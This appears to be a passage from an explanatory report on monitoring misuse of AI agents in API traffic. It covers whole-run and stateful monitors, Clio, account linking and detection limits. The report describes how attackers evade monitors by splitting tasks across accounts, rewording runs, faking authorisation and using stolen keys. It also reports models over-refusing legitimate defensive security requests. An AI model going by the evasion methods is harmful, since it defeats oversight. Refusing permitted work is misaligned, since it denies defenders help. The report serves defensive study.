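The real "in window" figures are probably lower, because the researchers chose the thresholds after seeing the results. When they set the threshold beforehand, using 58 other harmless runs, the share of harmful runs that the whole-run, action-framed monitor flagged in the window fell from 43% to 21%. It flagged 74% before the window opened and fewer than 1% after it closed. Its false positive rate was 13%, above the cap.

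Most of these early flags had a reason. The researchers inspected 21 and found that 18 fell on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or searching for someone's login details. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, because the label marked the start of the harm too late. One was baseless. If a flag only sends the run to a reviewer, an early one is a useful warning. If a flag blocks the customer, an early one could also stop a firm that is drafting a fake phishing email to train its own staff.

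Refusals caused another kind of false alarm. In one set of runs, the agent refuses at the point where it would first have committed to something harmful. Most action-framed monitors flagged 28% to 48% of these runs, always because of earlier messages. The content-framed monitor usually flagged the refusal too, with average scores between 8.0 and 9.3 on nearly every model. Pramod and colleagues count all these flags as false positives because the agent did no harm. But a developer looking for customers who attempt misuse might count many of them as correct.

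### Summaries of summaries

Anthropic had to monitor real traffic of this kind after October 2024, when it released computer use, which lets Claude operate a desktop by clicking and typing. A request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which produces fake clicks on advertisements to collect money. A single exchange looks the same in both cases, but thousands of clicks on the same advertisements do not look like testing.

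Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe the method Anthropic used:

1. A language model summarises each exchange, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and include screenshots, in a few hundred tokens. The summary covers what the user wanted and any real-world outcomes.
2. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report describes the types of use and possible harms, and cites representative exchanges.
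3. The model also assigns the report a harm level, using written definitions and examples.
4. Staff review the most worrying reports. They read the cited exchanges and a random sample of others before deciding whether to warn or ban the user.

In the Oxford terms, the view in the second step is a set of summaries, the cadence is once per batch, and the score is a harm level. The method can reveal patterns that wouldn't show up in a classifier's score for any single exchange. The model also had instructions to report obvious harms missing from its list, so it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

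Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the exchange summaries with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to decide whether harm had occurred and 98% complete enough. They also found the second-level reports "highly reliable indicators of usage patterns", but the post gives no recall or false positive rate for them. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst behaviour the staff found was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. There may have been little serious misuse, or the summaries may have missed some of it.

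A summary will probably also repeat any false tool result, such as a report of a purchase that never went through.

### Does this work on API traffic?

The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques "are poorly understood." For customers' agents, much of the uncertainty comes from differences between test runs and real traffic.

The tools in the split tasks never ran. Gemma 4 was given the harmful goal and made up each result, so the results could contain clues that real ones wouldn't. The researchers rewrote 50 runs without giving Gemma the goal, and the AUC barely changed, from 0.885 to 0.881. This makes clues from the goal unlikely, but it doesn't show how the monitors would handle real server logs or screenshots. The benchmark's agent also usually explains each step before taking it. Customers' agents may make tool calls without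 comment, though the developer can then read the model's reasoning.

#### When part of the history is missing

Every monitor in the study had access to the whole run. A developer may not, depending on how the customer shortens a long history.

Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a setting that replaces old tool results with placeholders. By default, it takes effect above 100,000 input tokens and keeps the three most recent tool uses. Anthropic makes this edit on its own servers after the customer sends the full history, so a monitor could still read all of it.

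Compaction removes more because it replaces older messages with a summary, which later requests can include in place of the originals. Either Claude or the customer's own software can write the summary, according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, compaction shrinks a history of nearly 100,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 3,000.

Suppose the customer in the phishing example had compacted the history after message 52. At message 67, a monitor reading only the current request would find a summary of the earlier work and an instruction to email a financial report to an outside address. If the summary described the login as routine portal access, the email might look normal.

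Anthropic's check on edited histories gives only limited protection against this. Anthropic now rejects many edits that customers' own software used to make, so some customers have moved towards compaction on Anthropic's servers. But a customer can still replace the whole history with its own summary, because that leaves no earlier reasoning for the check to compare.

The benchmark gives a rough idea of how much missing history weakens a monitor. The monitor that reads the whole run caught 94% of harmful split tasks. In the extreme case, where the monitor reads only the agent's latest message, it caught 78%. On injection, recall fell from 99.7% to 82%. A monitor without the history is therefore still useful, at least when the agent explains its steps.

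The developer received the missing messages in earlier requests. If it scored or summarised each exchange on arrival, compaction can't erase that record. Hierarchical summarisation has this advantage, and because it groups exchanges by user, it doesn't need to rebuild each run. But its report comes after the exchanges it covers, so it can't stop the first harmful action.

Edited histories are another reason to judge the latest action. Anthropic lets customers insert their own replies into the history, so a monitor that scores the whole history may attribute those replies to the model. The developer knows that the latest reply came from its model. If the developer scores that reply before releasing it, it can also stop a tool call before the scaffold runs it.

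A developer can also judge a run from a language model's internal states, whereas the Oxford monitors read only text. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes a detector that does this. The model's state at each point depends only on the text up to that point, so the detector can score the run at every step without waiting for it to end.

#### Too many false alarms

A 10% false positive rate is far too high for most API traffic. In the earlier example of 10 harmful and 10,000 harmless runs a day, a monitor with 94% recall would correctly flag about 9 harmful runs and, at that rate, raise 1,000 false alarms.

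Pramod and colleagues chose 10% because many of their monitors couldn't meet a stricter limit. They tried the three main prompts with Gemma 4 on both threats, and in five of the six combinations no threshold kept false positives to 2%. More encouragingly, Claude Haiku 4.5, judging the latest action with the whole run in view, caught 55% of harmful split tasks without flagging any of about 130 harmless runs. With so few harmless runs, though, the true false positive rate could still be around 2%, or about 200 false alarms a day in the same example.

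Setting the alarm threshold well can control the number of false alarms, but it can't make up for a weak classifier. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compared several threshold-setting methods on harmful conversations and model outputs, and all of them kept false alarms within the chosen limit. Recall was close to 100% with a classifier trained for that kind of detection, and below 80% with Llama Guard on a different set of conversations.

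OpenAI can tolerate more false alarms from a monitor of its own agents than from a monitor of customers' agents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor the company added after a long-running model behaved unexpectedly during internal use. The monitor reads the whole run and can pause the session and alert the user, who can tell the model to continue if the alarm is false. With a customer's agent, the developer can withhold the next reply, but it usually can't ask the end user what is going on.

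#### Attackers and divided jobs

The benchmark's attackers make no serious attempt to evade the monitors. In a small follow-up, Pramod and colleagues had a model reword runs that a monitor had already caught. The reworded runs evaded the monitor in at most 5 of 40 cases, but the model could change only the wording, not the agent's actions. They point to a harder test, SLEIGHT-Bench, in which the agent is the attacker and can choose actions that look innocent. At a 1% false positive rate, a monitor built on Claude Opus 4.6 missed 20 of the 40 attacks in that benchmark on all ten tries.

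A customer can also divide one job among several agents, each with its own history. A coordinating agent might ask one agent to write the phishing email and another to log in to the portal. Pramod and colleagues suggest watching the coordinator, since its history contains every request. That works only if the coordinator runs on the same developer's model. If it runs elsewhere, the developer receives the pieces as separate runs and has to work out that they are related.

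## How can misuse spread over many sessions and accounts be found?

Suppose a developer receives one request about Northfield, the invented logistics firm, from each of three accounts. The first request is for an agent to list the software versions on Northfield's public servers. The second is to check which of 200 staff logins still work, and the third is for a script that copies Northfield's customer records to another server. These requests might come from a security tester, an IT department and a database engineer, each with a good reason to ask, or they might all come from one thief using three accounts.

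A monitor that reads one context at a time can't tell these situations apart. A context is all the text the model receives for one answer, including the history. The monitor computes its score from that text, so a thief and an engineer who send the same text get the same score. A lower threshold would catch the thief but also flag the engineer. A more capable monitor would have the same problem, because the evidence against the thief is in the other two accounts.

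In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how much harder divided requests are to detect than jailbreak prompts. They took questions that safety-trained models refuse, had a model split them into innocent-looking parts, and ran Meta's Llama Guard 3 on each part to see whether it could distinguish them from parts of permitted questions. The classifier's AUC was 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.71 for jailbreak prompts. Training it on the same kinds of attack raised its AUC to 0.76 for divided requests and 0.89 for jailbreak prompts.

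### Keeping one account's most suspicious requests

If all the parts come from one account, the developer can assess them together. The 2025 study tested this with a stateful monitor, which keeps evidence from earlier requests to help assess a new one. A simple version rereads the account's latest requests, up to about 100. This works when many of them are harmful, but in a busy account, so many harmless requests soon follow the harmful ones that the monitor no longer rereads them.

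The researchers therefore kept the 30 requests with the highest suspicion scores, however old they were, from histories of up to 400 requests. A language model read this list with each new request and decided whether the user was harmful. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. With a smaller judge already trained on the attacks, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Large amounts of harmless traffic still caused many false alarms.

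The method assumes that one person's requests all arrive under one stable account. In the Northfield case, each account's list would hold a single mildly suspicious request.

### Clio: searching for patterns after the fact

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe an early system that Anthropic built to find patterns across accounts. Hierarchical summarisation groups exchanges by user, whereas Clio groups conversations by content, whoever sent them:

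1. A language model describes each conversation, for example by naming the task.
2. Another model turns the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into clusters. It assigns each one to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, moves each centre to the middle of its cluster, and repeats.
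4. A language model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and summary.
5. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, which staff can browse on a map.

Clio put 94% of 19,476 invented conversations with known topics in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

In one cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found they were working together, and removed them. In another cluster, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play. Several of these networks used formats that a simple search for matching text would have missed.

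Clio can also show where classifiers go wrong. Anthropic had Claude rate how concerning conversations were, then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the classifiers often flagged combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons and often failed to flag translations of explicit material.

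Anthropic leaves small clusters out of its published research, including its study of tool calls, but keeps them in its safety searches. In those searches, authorised staff can trace a cluster back to its accounts. Anthropic also runs the searches on part of its API traffic, although the published findings come from Claude.ai. Staff review suspicious clusters before acting, because the groupings and summaries can be wrong.

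Clio is poorly suited to finding a rare but serious case because it relies on patterns across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues also caution that its results can't prove a kind of misuse is absent. Like hierarchical summarisation, it works only after the fact. That may be soon enough to stop a spam operation that runs for months, but too late for a break-in, which can be over within hours.

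### Judging related requests as they arrive

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, present a monitor that can refuse a request because of what other accounts have sent. It handles each new request in five steps:

1. A standard monitor reads the current context and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. Another model turns the context into an embedding.
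3. The system compares the embedding with the centres of the existing clusters. The request joins the nearest cluster or, if none is close enough, starts a new one.
4. The cluster stores the context with its score, drops duplicates and sorts the rest by suspicion.
5. If there is enough evidence, a language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious stored contexts and either allows or refuses it. All other requests go ahead without this check.

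The matching rule in step 3 is

j* = the cluster j with the largest e · c_j

join cluster j* if e · c_j* ≥ τ; otherwise start a new cluster

Here e is the embedding of the new request, c_j is the centre of cluster j, and τ is a threshold that the developer sets. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. If a centre is (0.8, 0.6) and a request is (0.6, 0.8), the result is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, a close match. A request at (−0.6, 0.8) gives −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, which means no similarity by this measure. Real embeddings are far longer, but the calculation is the same. When a request joins a cluster, the system adjusts the centre.

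A request can reach the language model in step 5 if its own score is high, but not high enough for an immediate refusal. It can also get there if at least k earlier contexts were each suspicious enough and the cluster's k highest scores add up to more than a set total. Several moderate scores can therefore trigger a review that none would trigger alone.

#### An example with four accounts

We can extend the example of the three requests about Northfield by adding a fourth account, which belongs to Northfield's own maintenance agent. In this example, τ is 0.80, and a score of 0.70 is enough on its own to send a request to the language model. We set k to 2, so a cluster needs two earlier contexts with scores of at least 0.30, and its two highest scores must add up to at least 0.90.

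| Account | Request | Score | Match with the cluster | Sum of the two highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | List the software versions on Northfield's public servers | 0.35 | Starts the cluster | 0.35 (only one) |
| B (Northfield) | Free disk space on db-03 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| C | Check which of 200 staff logins work | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| D | Write a script that copies the customer records to another server | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

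No score reaches 0.70, so a standard monitor with that threshold would pass all four requests. Account D's request brings the sum to 0.95, and the earlier requests from A and C both scored above 0.30. The language model therefore reads D's request together with those two. Northfield's agent is in the same cluster because it works on the same firm's servers, but its score is too low for it to be included in the evidence.

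If the language model judges that the three requests are parts of a break-in, it refuses D's request and doesn't write the script. A and C still have the answers they already received.

#### What each request costs

Comparing a new request with every earlier one would be slow, and redoing all the clusters each time would be much slower. The online monitor compares it only with the cluster centres. The cost per request is

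T = O(1) + O(d·M + M log M) + q·C

The O notation describes how the amount of computation grows. The O(1) term is for the standard monitor, whose computation doesn't depend on how much traffic the system has stored. The middle term covers comparing an embedding of d numbers with M centres and sorting the results. C is the computation needed for the language model's review, and q is 1 if the request goes to review and 0 otherwise.

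Suppose each embedding has 1,000 numbers and the system has sorted a million earlier contexts into 5,000 clusters. Comparing a new request with every cluster's centre takes about 5 million multiplications, while comparing it with every context would take about a billion. Redoing the clusters by comparing every pair of contexts would take on the order of a million billion multiplications.

### How well the online monitor works

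Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on hacking exercises. A weaker model coordinated each exercise and assigned pieces of it to GPT-5.2 agents, each with a fresh context. The monitors received only the GPT-5.2 contexts. For background traffic, the researchers used public records of coding agents and web assistants at work, with either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. They ran 50 attacks and repeated the test five times with new background samples.

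The standard and stateful monitors both used GPT-4.1 mini with the same safety instructions. A campaign, meaning all the requests that serve one attack, counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. A harmless conversation counted as a false positive if it contained a refusal.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
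| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard, lower threshold | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful, looser settings | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The benefit of keeping evidence across accounts is clearest in the last two rows. To catch 85% of campaigns, the standard monitor had to interrupt more than twice as many harmless conversations as the monitor that kept this evidence.

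The standard monitor still catches more than half of the campaigns in every row, so the pieces of these attacks often looked suspicious on their own. In an earlier test in the same paper, a standard monitor caught nearly all attacks that stayed in one context, but only about 20% of divided attacks at modest false positive rates. The benefit of a stateful monitor therefore seems to depend heavily on how well the attacker disguises each piece and on how the test counts a success.

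#### Time and delay

At 100 to 1, the paper's measure of time to detection fell by nearly a third, from 37.2 harmful steps with the standard monitor to 25.4 with the stateful one. Some of that gain comes from missing fewer campaigns, because the measure counts a missed campaign at its full length and recall rose from 68.3% to 85.0%. The stateful monitor shortens attacks but doesn't prevent their early stages, and an attacker can get a lot done in 25 steps.

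About 99% of requests took little longer than with the standard monitor. The rest had to wait for the language model to read the stored evidence. The system's memory use grew in proportion to the number of clusters.

#### More harmless traffic makes it harder

The stateful monitor caught 81% to 87% of campaigns at 10 to 1 but only 65.8% at 100 to 1. Part of this drop comes from the stricter false positive rate in the second comparison. The standard monitor's recall fell too, although it scores each context by itself, so the volume of other traffic can't affect its scores.

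Extra traffic does make the stateful monitor less accurate, though. At 10 to 1, it reached up to 87.2% recall with a false positive rate of 3.09% or less, while at 100 to 1, reaching 85.0% recall required a false positive rate of 4.30%. This is probably because more harmless requests land in each cluster by chance, and some of them look mildly suspicious. Brown and colleagues report that the stateful monitor still outperforms a standard monitor as harmless traffic grows very large, but by a smaller margin.

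Real traffic is probably even harder to monitor. Even 100 to 1 is a high rate of misuse for a public API, and with a false-positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor would interrupt about 400 of the 27,200 harmless conversations in one of the test streams. The researchers also treated the hacking exercises as forbidden for the test and drew the background mostly from ordinary software work, so the monitor had to separate hacking from programming. A developer would need to distinguish criminals from hired security testers, whose requests would fall into the same clusters. The researchers acknowledge in the reviewing model's instructions that the test policy can block legitimate defensive work.

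#### Two months of red-teaming

Six people attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months with full access to its scores and clusters. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. They found weaknesses that delayed reviews or caused too many false alarms, and the researchers changed the design in response. The final version can use evidence from several related clusters when it assesses a request.

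The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tend to reuse variations of the same prompt under different accounts. It flagged a harmful request more often when there was more related activity in other sessions. It also flagged 528 of the 644 sessions in which testers tried to mislead the reviewing model. But the researchers conclude that an attacker who works hard enough at disguise can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

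### When the parts are about different subjects

Clustering by meaning works best when the parts of an attack resemble one another. The Northfield requests all include the same firm's name, but a list of software versions and a database script could have little else in common.

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an embedding model trained on examples to place requests that serve the same harmful goal close together, even when their subjects differ. This training may also cause the model to group harmless requests on related topics with them. A second embedding model, without this training, measures ordinary similarity and keeps the harmless requests from triggering an alarm. The system uses no account data, and its checks can run while the main model is still processing the request.

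The researchers built a set of 3.62 million requests that included the parts of about 8,700 harmful goals. They tested the system on goals it hadn't seen in training, and it caught more than 76% of them with a false positive rate below 0.2%.

That false positive rate is much lower than the online monitor's, but the tests differ too much to rank the systems. TwinGate's test used separate questions and instructions, while Brown and colleagues used agents' conversations. False alarms also add up over an agent's run. At a rate of 0.2% per request, about 8% of harmless 41-request runs would contain at least one if the errors were independent.

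### Evidence that links accounts

The text of two requests can suggest that they belong to the same plan, but other records give better evidence that they come from the same person or organisation. Anthropic had both kinds of evidence about the campaigns to copy its models. Its records showed links such as shared payment methods, and it found near-identical prompts arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. One of these prompts asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, an unremarkable request from a single customer.

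Each kind of evidence also has innocent explanations.

| Evidence | What it may indicate | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Several accounts use the same payment card | One person or group pays for all of them | A firm pays for several teams |
| Several accounts use the same network address | They share an operator or a reselling service | The customers share an office network or a cloud service |
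| Accounts start, stop or change task together | One program is dividing the work among them | Many businesses run scheduled jobs at the same hour |
| The same unusual text appears in many accounts | The accounts share a script or an operator | Customers copied a published template |
| An account suddenly behaves unlike its past | Someone may have stolen its credentials | The customer has launched a new product |

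Several signals together are stronger evidence that accounts are related than any one alone. Two accounts on one office network may be unrelated, but this is less likely if they also share a payment card and start sending the same prompt within a minute of each other.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a new account that was linked to past misuse by its proxies, which are servers that relay traffic and hide where it comes from. The account had a random email address and logged in through the same proxies as a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. The records also showed that the account was a reselling service with more than a dozen unrelated customers. A monitor that treated its history as one person's work would have mixed the customers' requests together.

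Stolen credentials cause the opposite problem, because a thief's requests arrive under a legitimate customer's account. An API key is the secret code that identifies a customer's program to the developer. If someone steals Northfield's key, the developer still sees Northfield's payment details, account age and good record. The best clue may be a change in behaviour, such as when an agent that has looked after one firm's servers for a year starts probing strangers' servers. Anthropic describes one case in which an attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks.

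Once Anthropic has linked suspicious accounts, it tries to trace them to an organisation so that it can act against the whole group. Banning accounts one at a time works poorly because the operators replace them. Neither Anthropic report includes a recall or false positive rate for these links, so outsiders can't tell how many groups Anthropic misses or how many unrelated customers it links by mistake.

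A developer sees only its own traffic, so Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers. In some cases, partners confirmed Anthropic's findings because they had seen the same groups on their own systems. Linking sessions and accounts also requires the developer to keep records, and Anthropic's safety searches with Clio leave out some customers with zero data retention agreements.

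### When accounts can't be linked

In the Northfield example, the cluster shows that three requests would be useful together, but not that one person received all three answers. The text, scores and clusters would have been identical if a tester, an IT department and an engineer had sent the same requests from separate accounts. The monitor can't distinguish the two cases without something else to connect the accounts.

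*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) finds that stateful defences weaken when a developer can't link accounts. It concludes that the developer needs further evidence or controls, such as reliable identity links or a cost for creating new identities.

Anthropic already makes new accounts somewhat harder to get. When it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, it can require users to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. Banned users can still get new accounts, though. After Anthropic banned one group's accounts in May 2026, the operator regained access within days and was using subscriptions under new identities within weeks.

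## What can the tokens not reveal?

Suppose Northfield's operations agent gets the new job of finding out whether an intruder on the firm's web server could reach its customer database. The system prompt now includes a statement that Northfield has authorised the test. The agent searches the web server, finds a database password in a settings file, uses it to log in to db-03, counts 48,210 customer records and writes a report.

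The developer receives all of this text, which is consistent with either a security test that Northfield ordered or a break-in. In a break-in, a thief who controls the web server could have written the system prompt, including the sentence about authorisation. Attackers made a false claim of this kind in a 2025 espionage campaign. The developer also cannot determine three other facts from the text.

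| Open fact | One situation | Another situation with the same text |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Northfield ordered the test | A thief wrote the system prompt |
| The system | db-03 holds real customer records | db-03 is a practice machine full of invented records |
| The tool result | The database returned the number 48,210 | A programmer typed the number into the scaffold |
| The action | The scaffold ran the login command | The scaffold discarded the command and made up a reply |

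Northfield's customers are in danger only if a thief is behind the run and the commands reached the real database.

A better classifier or probe can't settle these questions, because it would give identical texts identical scores. The model's private reasoning may help a monitor interpret the text, but the model has no information about this particular run beyond what is in its context.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) proves that no rule can reliably tell an authorised situation from an unauthorised one using only the visible text if that text is the same in both. A fixed rule gives the same answer in both situations, so it is wrong in one of them. A rule that answers "authorised" at random, with probability p, is right with probability p in the authorised situation and 1 − p in the other, which averages to one half. Xiao also built 64 pairs of office tasks with identical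 text but different permissions. A rule that used only the text was right in 64 of the 128 cases, and a rule that could look up the permission was right in all 128. These scores follow from how Xiao built the pairs, so they illustrate the proof but don't measure how a real monitor performs.

### How much a text can change the odds

Two real transcripts are rarely identical word for word. What matters is how likely a text is to come from each kind of situation. Bayes' rule shows how to use that information:

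P(H | x) / P(B | x) = [P(x | H) / P(x | B)] × [P(H) / P(B)]

Here x is the text, H means the run is harmful, and B means it is harmless. The last fraction is the prior odds of harm, before anyone reads the text, and the left fraction is the posterior odds, after reading it. The middle fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how often harmful and harmless runs produce this text.

Suppose that one in 50 runs like the one at Northfield is a break-in, so the prior odds are 1 to 49. If break-ins and authorised tests are equally likely to produce the text, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the probability of a break-in stays at 2% after reading it. A classifier that gives this text a 90% probability of harm is wrong about it, however well it does on other texts. If break-ins were 30 times as likely as authorised tests to produce the text, the odds would rise to 30 to 49, or a probability of 38%.

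A claim of authorisation does little to help a developer tell a tester from a thief, because a thief can write one just as easily. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of AI tools for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), advises testers to declare their permitted scope in every system prompt because "it costs nothing".

Claiming authorisation can even count against an honest user. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests that students sent to three language models while defending computer networks in a competition. The models refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers reworded the first group to remove the mention, refusals fell to 13.7%. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently. The researchers suggest that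 the models had learned to associate claims of authorisation with jailbreaks. The claim is a useful warning sign only if attackers make it more often than honest testers do, and a developer would need to know both rates to tell.

### The most that any monitor can catch

Most texts reveal something about harm without proving it. In every case, a monitor's recall minus its false positive rate can't exceed the total variation distance between harmful and harmless traffic as the developer observes it.

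Let P(x) be the probability that a harmful run produces the text x, and Q(x) the probability that a harmless run does. The distance is

TV(P, Q) = ½ × the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all possible texts x

The distance is 0 if both kinds of run produce every text equally often, and 1 if they have no texts in common. Because P and Q each sum to 1, P exceeds Q on some texts by the same total amount as it falls short on the others. The distance is therefore also the sum of P(x) − Q(x) over the texts that are more common in harmful runs.

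The proof of the limit is short. Let F be the set of texts that a monitor flags. Its recall is the sum of P(x) over F, and its false positive rate is the sum of Q(x) over F. So

recall − false positive rate = the sum of P(x) − Q(x) over F
≤ the sum of P(x) − Q(x) over all texts where P(x) > Q(x)
= TV(P, Q)

The middle step holds because the best choice of F includes every text with a positive difference and none with a negative one. A monitor that flags some texts at random only multiplies each difference by a number between 0 and 1, so the limit applies to it too.

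If the distance is 0.3 and the developer accepts a false positive rate of 1%, recall is at most 31%. With 10 harmful and 10,000 harmless runs a day, the best possible monitor would catch about three harmful runs and raise 100 false alarms. If the distance is 0, recall can't exceed the false positive rate, so a monitor that catches 80% of break-ins must also flag at least 80% of authorised tests.

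#### An example with four kinds of text

Suppose that every run that looks like an intrusion produces one of four kinds of text, in these invented proportions:

| What the text contains | Share of break-ins | Share of authorised tests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scan for weaknesses that names a client and dates | 20% | 50% | −30 points |
| A scan with no client named | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| An attempt to erase login records | 25% | 9% | +16 points |
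| Bulk copying of customer records | 15% | 1% | +14 points |

The positive differences add up to 30 points, so the distance is 0.3. A monitor that flags the last two kinds of text has a false positive rate of 10% and a recall of 40%, which is exactly the limit. A monitor that flags only bulk copying has a false positive rate of 1% and a recall of 15%, well below the limit of 31%. The best achievable recall at a given false positive rate may be lower than the limit.

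#### Which harmless runs go into the comparison

How different harmful runs look from harmless ones depends on which harmless runs the developer compares them with. Suppose authorised security tests make up 0.5% of harmless traffic and nothing else harmless looks like an intrusion. A monitor that flags everything resembling an intrusion would catch every break-in with a false positive rate of 0.5%, but it would also flag every authorised test. The false positive rate can therefore be low across all harmless traffic and very high among people whose legitimate work resembles an attack.

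A monitor's recall minus its false positive rate gives a minimum for the distance. The whole-run monitor that Pramod and colleagues tested caught 94% of harmful split tasks while flagging at most 10% of harmless runs, so the distance in their benchmark is at least 0.84. But their harmless runs have harmless goals, so the result doesn't show that a monitor could tell a break-in from the same steps taken with permission.

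#### Why a better classifier stops helping

A better classifier can bring a developer closer to the limit, but only more observation can raise that limit. The limit is already based on everything the developer observes, including account records and earlier sessions. Adding another kind of observation never lowers the distance, because a monitor can ignore it. The distance grows if the new observation tends to differ between harmful and harmless runs.

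Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, state the same bound for a different kind of monitor. They had AI agents write programs for games and office tasks, along with checks to report when a program stopped working. After the researchers changed the environment, the checks missed half or more of the failures in four of five domains. The researchers then added 32 checks on other statistics from the execution records, without changing the programs. This eliminated most of the misses, even when the statistics were chosen at random. The execution records already contained the missing evidence in that experiment, but a developer whose API traffic lacks the evidence has to get it from somewhere else.

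### What the text does give away

The Northfield example is probably unusually hard, because real attackers have to keep their story consistent over many steps, they often reveal what they want, and some requests break the rules whatever their purpose.

#### Long runs contain many clues

One weak clue changes the odds of a break-in only slightly, but the effects of independent clues multiply. If a long run contains ten independent clues, each twice as likely in a break-in as in a test, they multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Prior odds of 1 to 49 become 1,024 to 49, a probability of about 95%. Someone posing as a testing firm has to invent the clients, dates and reports that a real firm would have and keep them consistent for months, which leaves many chances to make a mistake.

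The number of samples needed for detection grows quickly as the evidence in each one gets weaker. If δ is the distance for a single sample, reliable detection takes on the order of 1/δ² independent samples, according to a result cited in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), a paper on spotting AI-written essays. That is about 100 samples at a distance of 0.1 and 10,000 at 0.01, while at a distance of 0 no number is enough. *Detecting Arbitrary Planted Subgraphs in Random Graphs* (2025) uses a related inequality for independent steps, in which the distance for the whole sequence is at most the sum of the distances for the steps. A run of 40 steps with a distance of 0.005 each therefore has a total distance of at most 0.2. These figures are only a rough guide for agent runs, whose steps depend on one another, but a longer run still helps only if its steps contain some evidence.

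A thief also has much less to fake than this argument assumes. In a real break-in, the tool results are consistent because they are true, so the thief only has to fake the permission, which takes one sentence. A practice machine's results are just as easy to keep consistent, because they come from real software.

Developers' own research on testing suggests that even invented surroundings can be convincing. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), the rates at which GPT-5.2 showed signs of suspecting a test in simulated deployments were within 2.6 times those in real use, much closer than in traditional tests. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) mentions a method that comes close to the realism of genuine conversations by replaying records of real agent runs and adding a test prompt at the end. In *SayDo*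 (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, the models rarely remarked that their surroundings were simulated, though the camera images didn't look like photographs. A dedicated monitor might notice more than the models in these studies noticed or mentioned, but the results give a developer little reason to assume that a fake run will be recognizable.

#### Intent often shows

People who misuse a model often say what they want, and an agent's reasoning may repeat it. A request for a ransom note is hard to mistake for a security test. A monitor that looks for such statements will catch careless attackers, who may well be the majority.

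Statements of intent are less useful against someone who knows that the developer is reading. When an agent causes harm by accident, there is also no harmful intent to state. If the note about off-site copies was out of date, Northfield lost its old backups even though the user and the agent meant well and the text contained no sign of bad intent.

#### Some content breaks the rules whatever its purpose

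A developer can avoid the question of permission by banning a kind of content, such as instructions for nerve agents, for everyone and for any purpose. Every run that contains the content is then a violation, so the distance between forbidden and permitted runs can be close to 1.

For hacking, a developer can draw the line by how directly usable the answer is. *CyberDualEval* (2026) splits each of 430 tasks about software flaws into three phases. The model has to explain the flaw, then produce a proof of concept (a minimal input that shows the flaw is real, for example by making a program crash), and then produce a working exploit. A classifier can tell an explanation from an exploit without knowing who asked.

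When models refuse legitimate requests, they deny help to people defending systems. The models that Campbell and colleagues studied refused 12.2% of the students' legitimate requests overall, but 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software and 43.8% of those about making systems harder to attack.

### Which harms are hardest to judge from text

Security experts can't always tell from the text alone whether a request is benign or high-risk. For *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), three experts agreed on a set of 150 cybersecurity requests: 50 benign, 50 high-risk and 50 ambiguous. They called a request ambiguous if the capability had both good and bad uses, or if the text didn't fully specify the authorisation, target or setting. The researchers chose the equal group sizes, so the numbers don't show how common ambiguous requests are in real traffic.

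The three arguments apply unevenly to different kinds of harm:

| Kind of harm | Is a false story hard to keep up? | Does intent show in the text? | Can a ban on content work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical or biological weapons | It hardly matters, because the answer is dangerous in any story | Often, though the policy doesn't depend on it | Yes, at some cost to researchers |
| Ransomware and extortion | It hardly matters | Usually, because the demand is part of the text | Yes |
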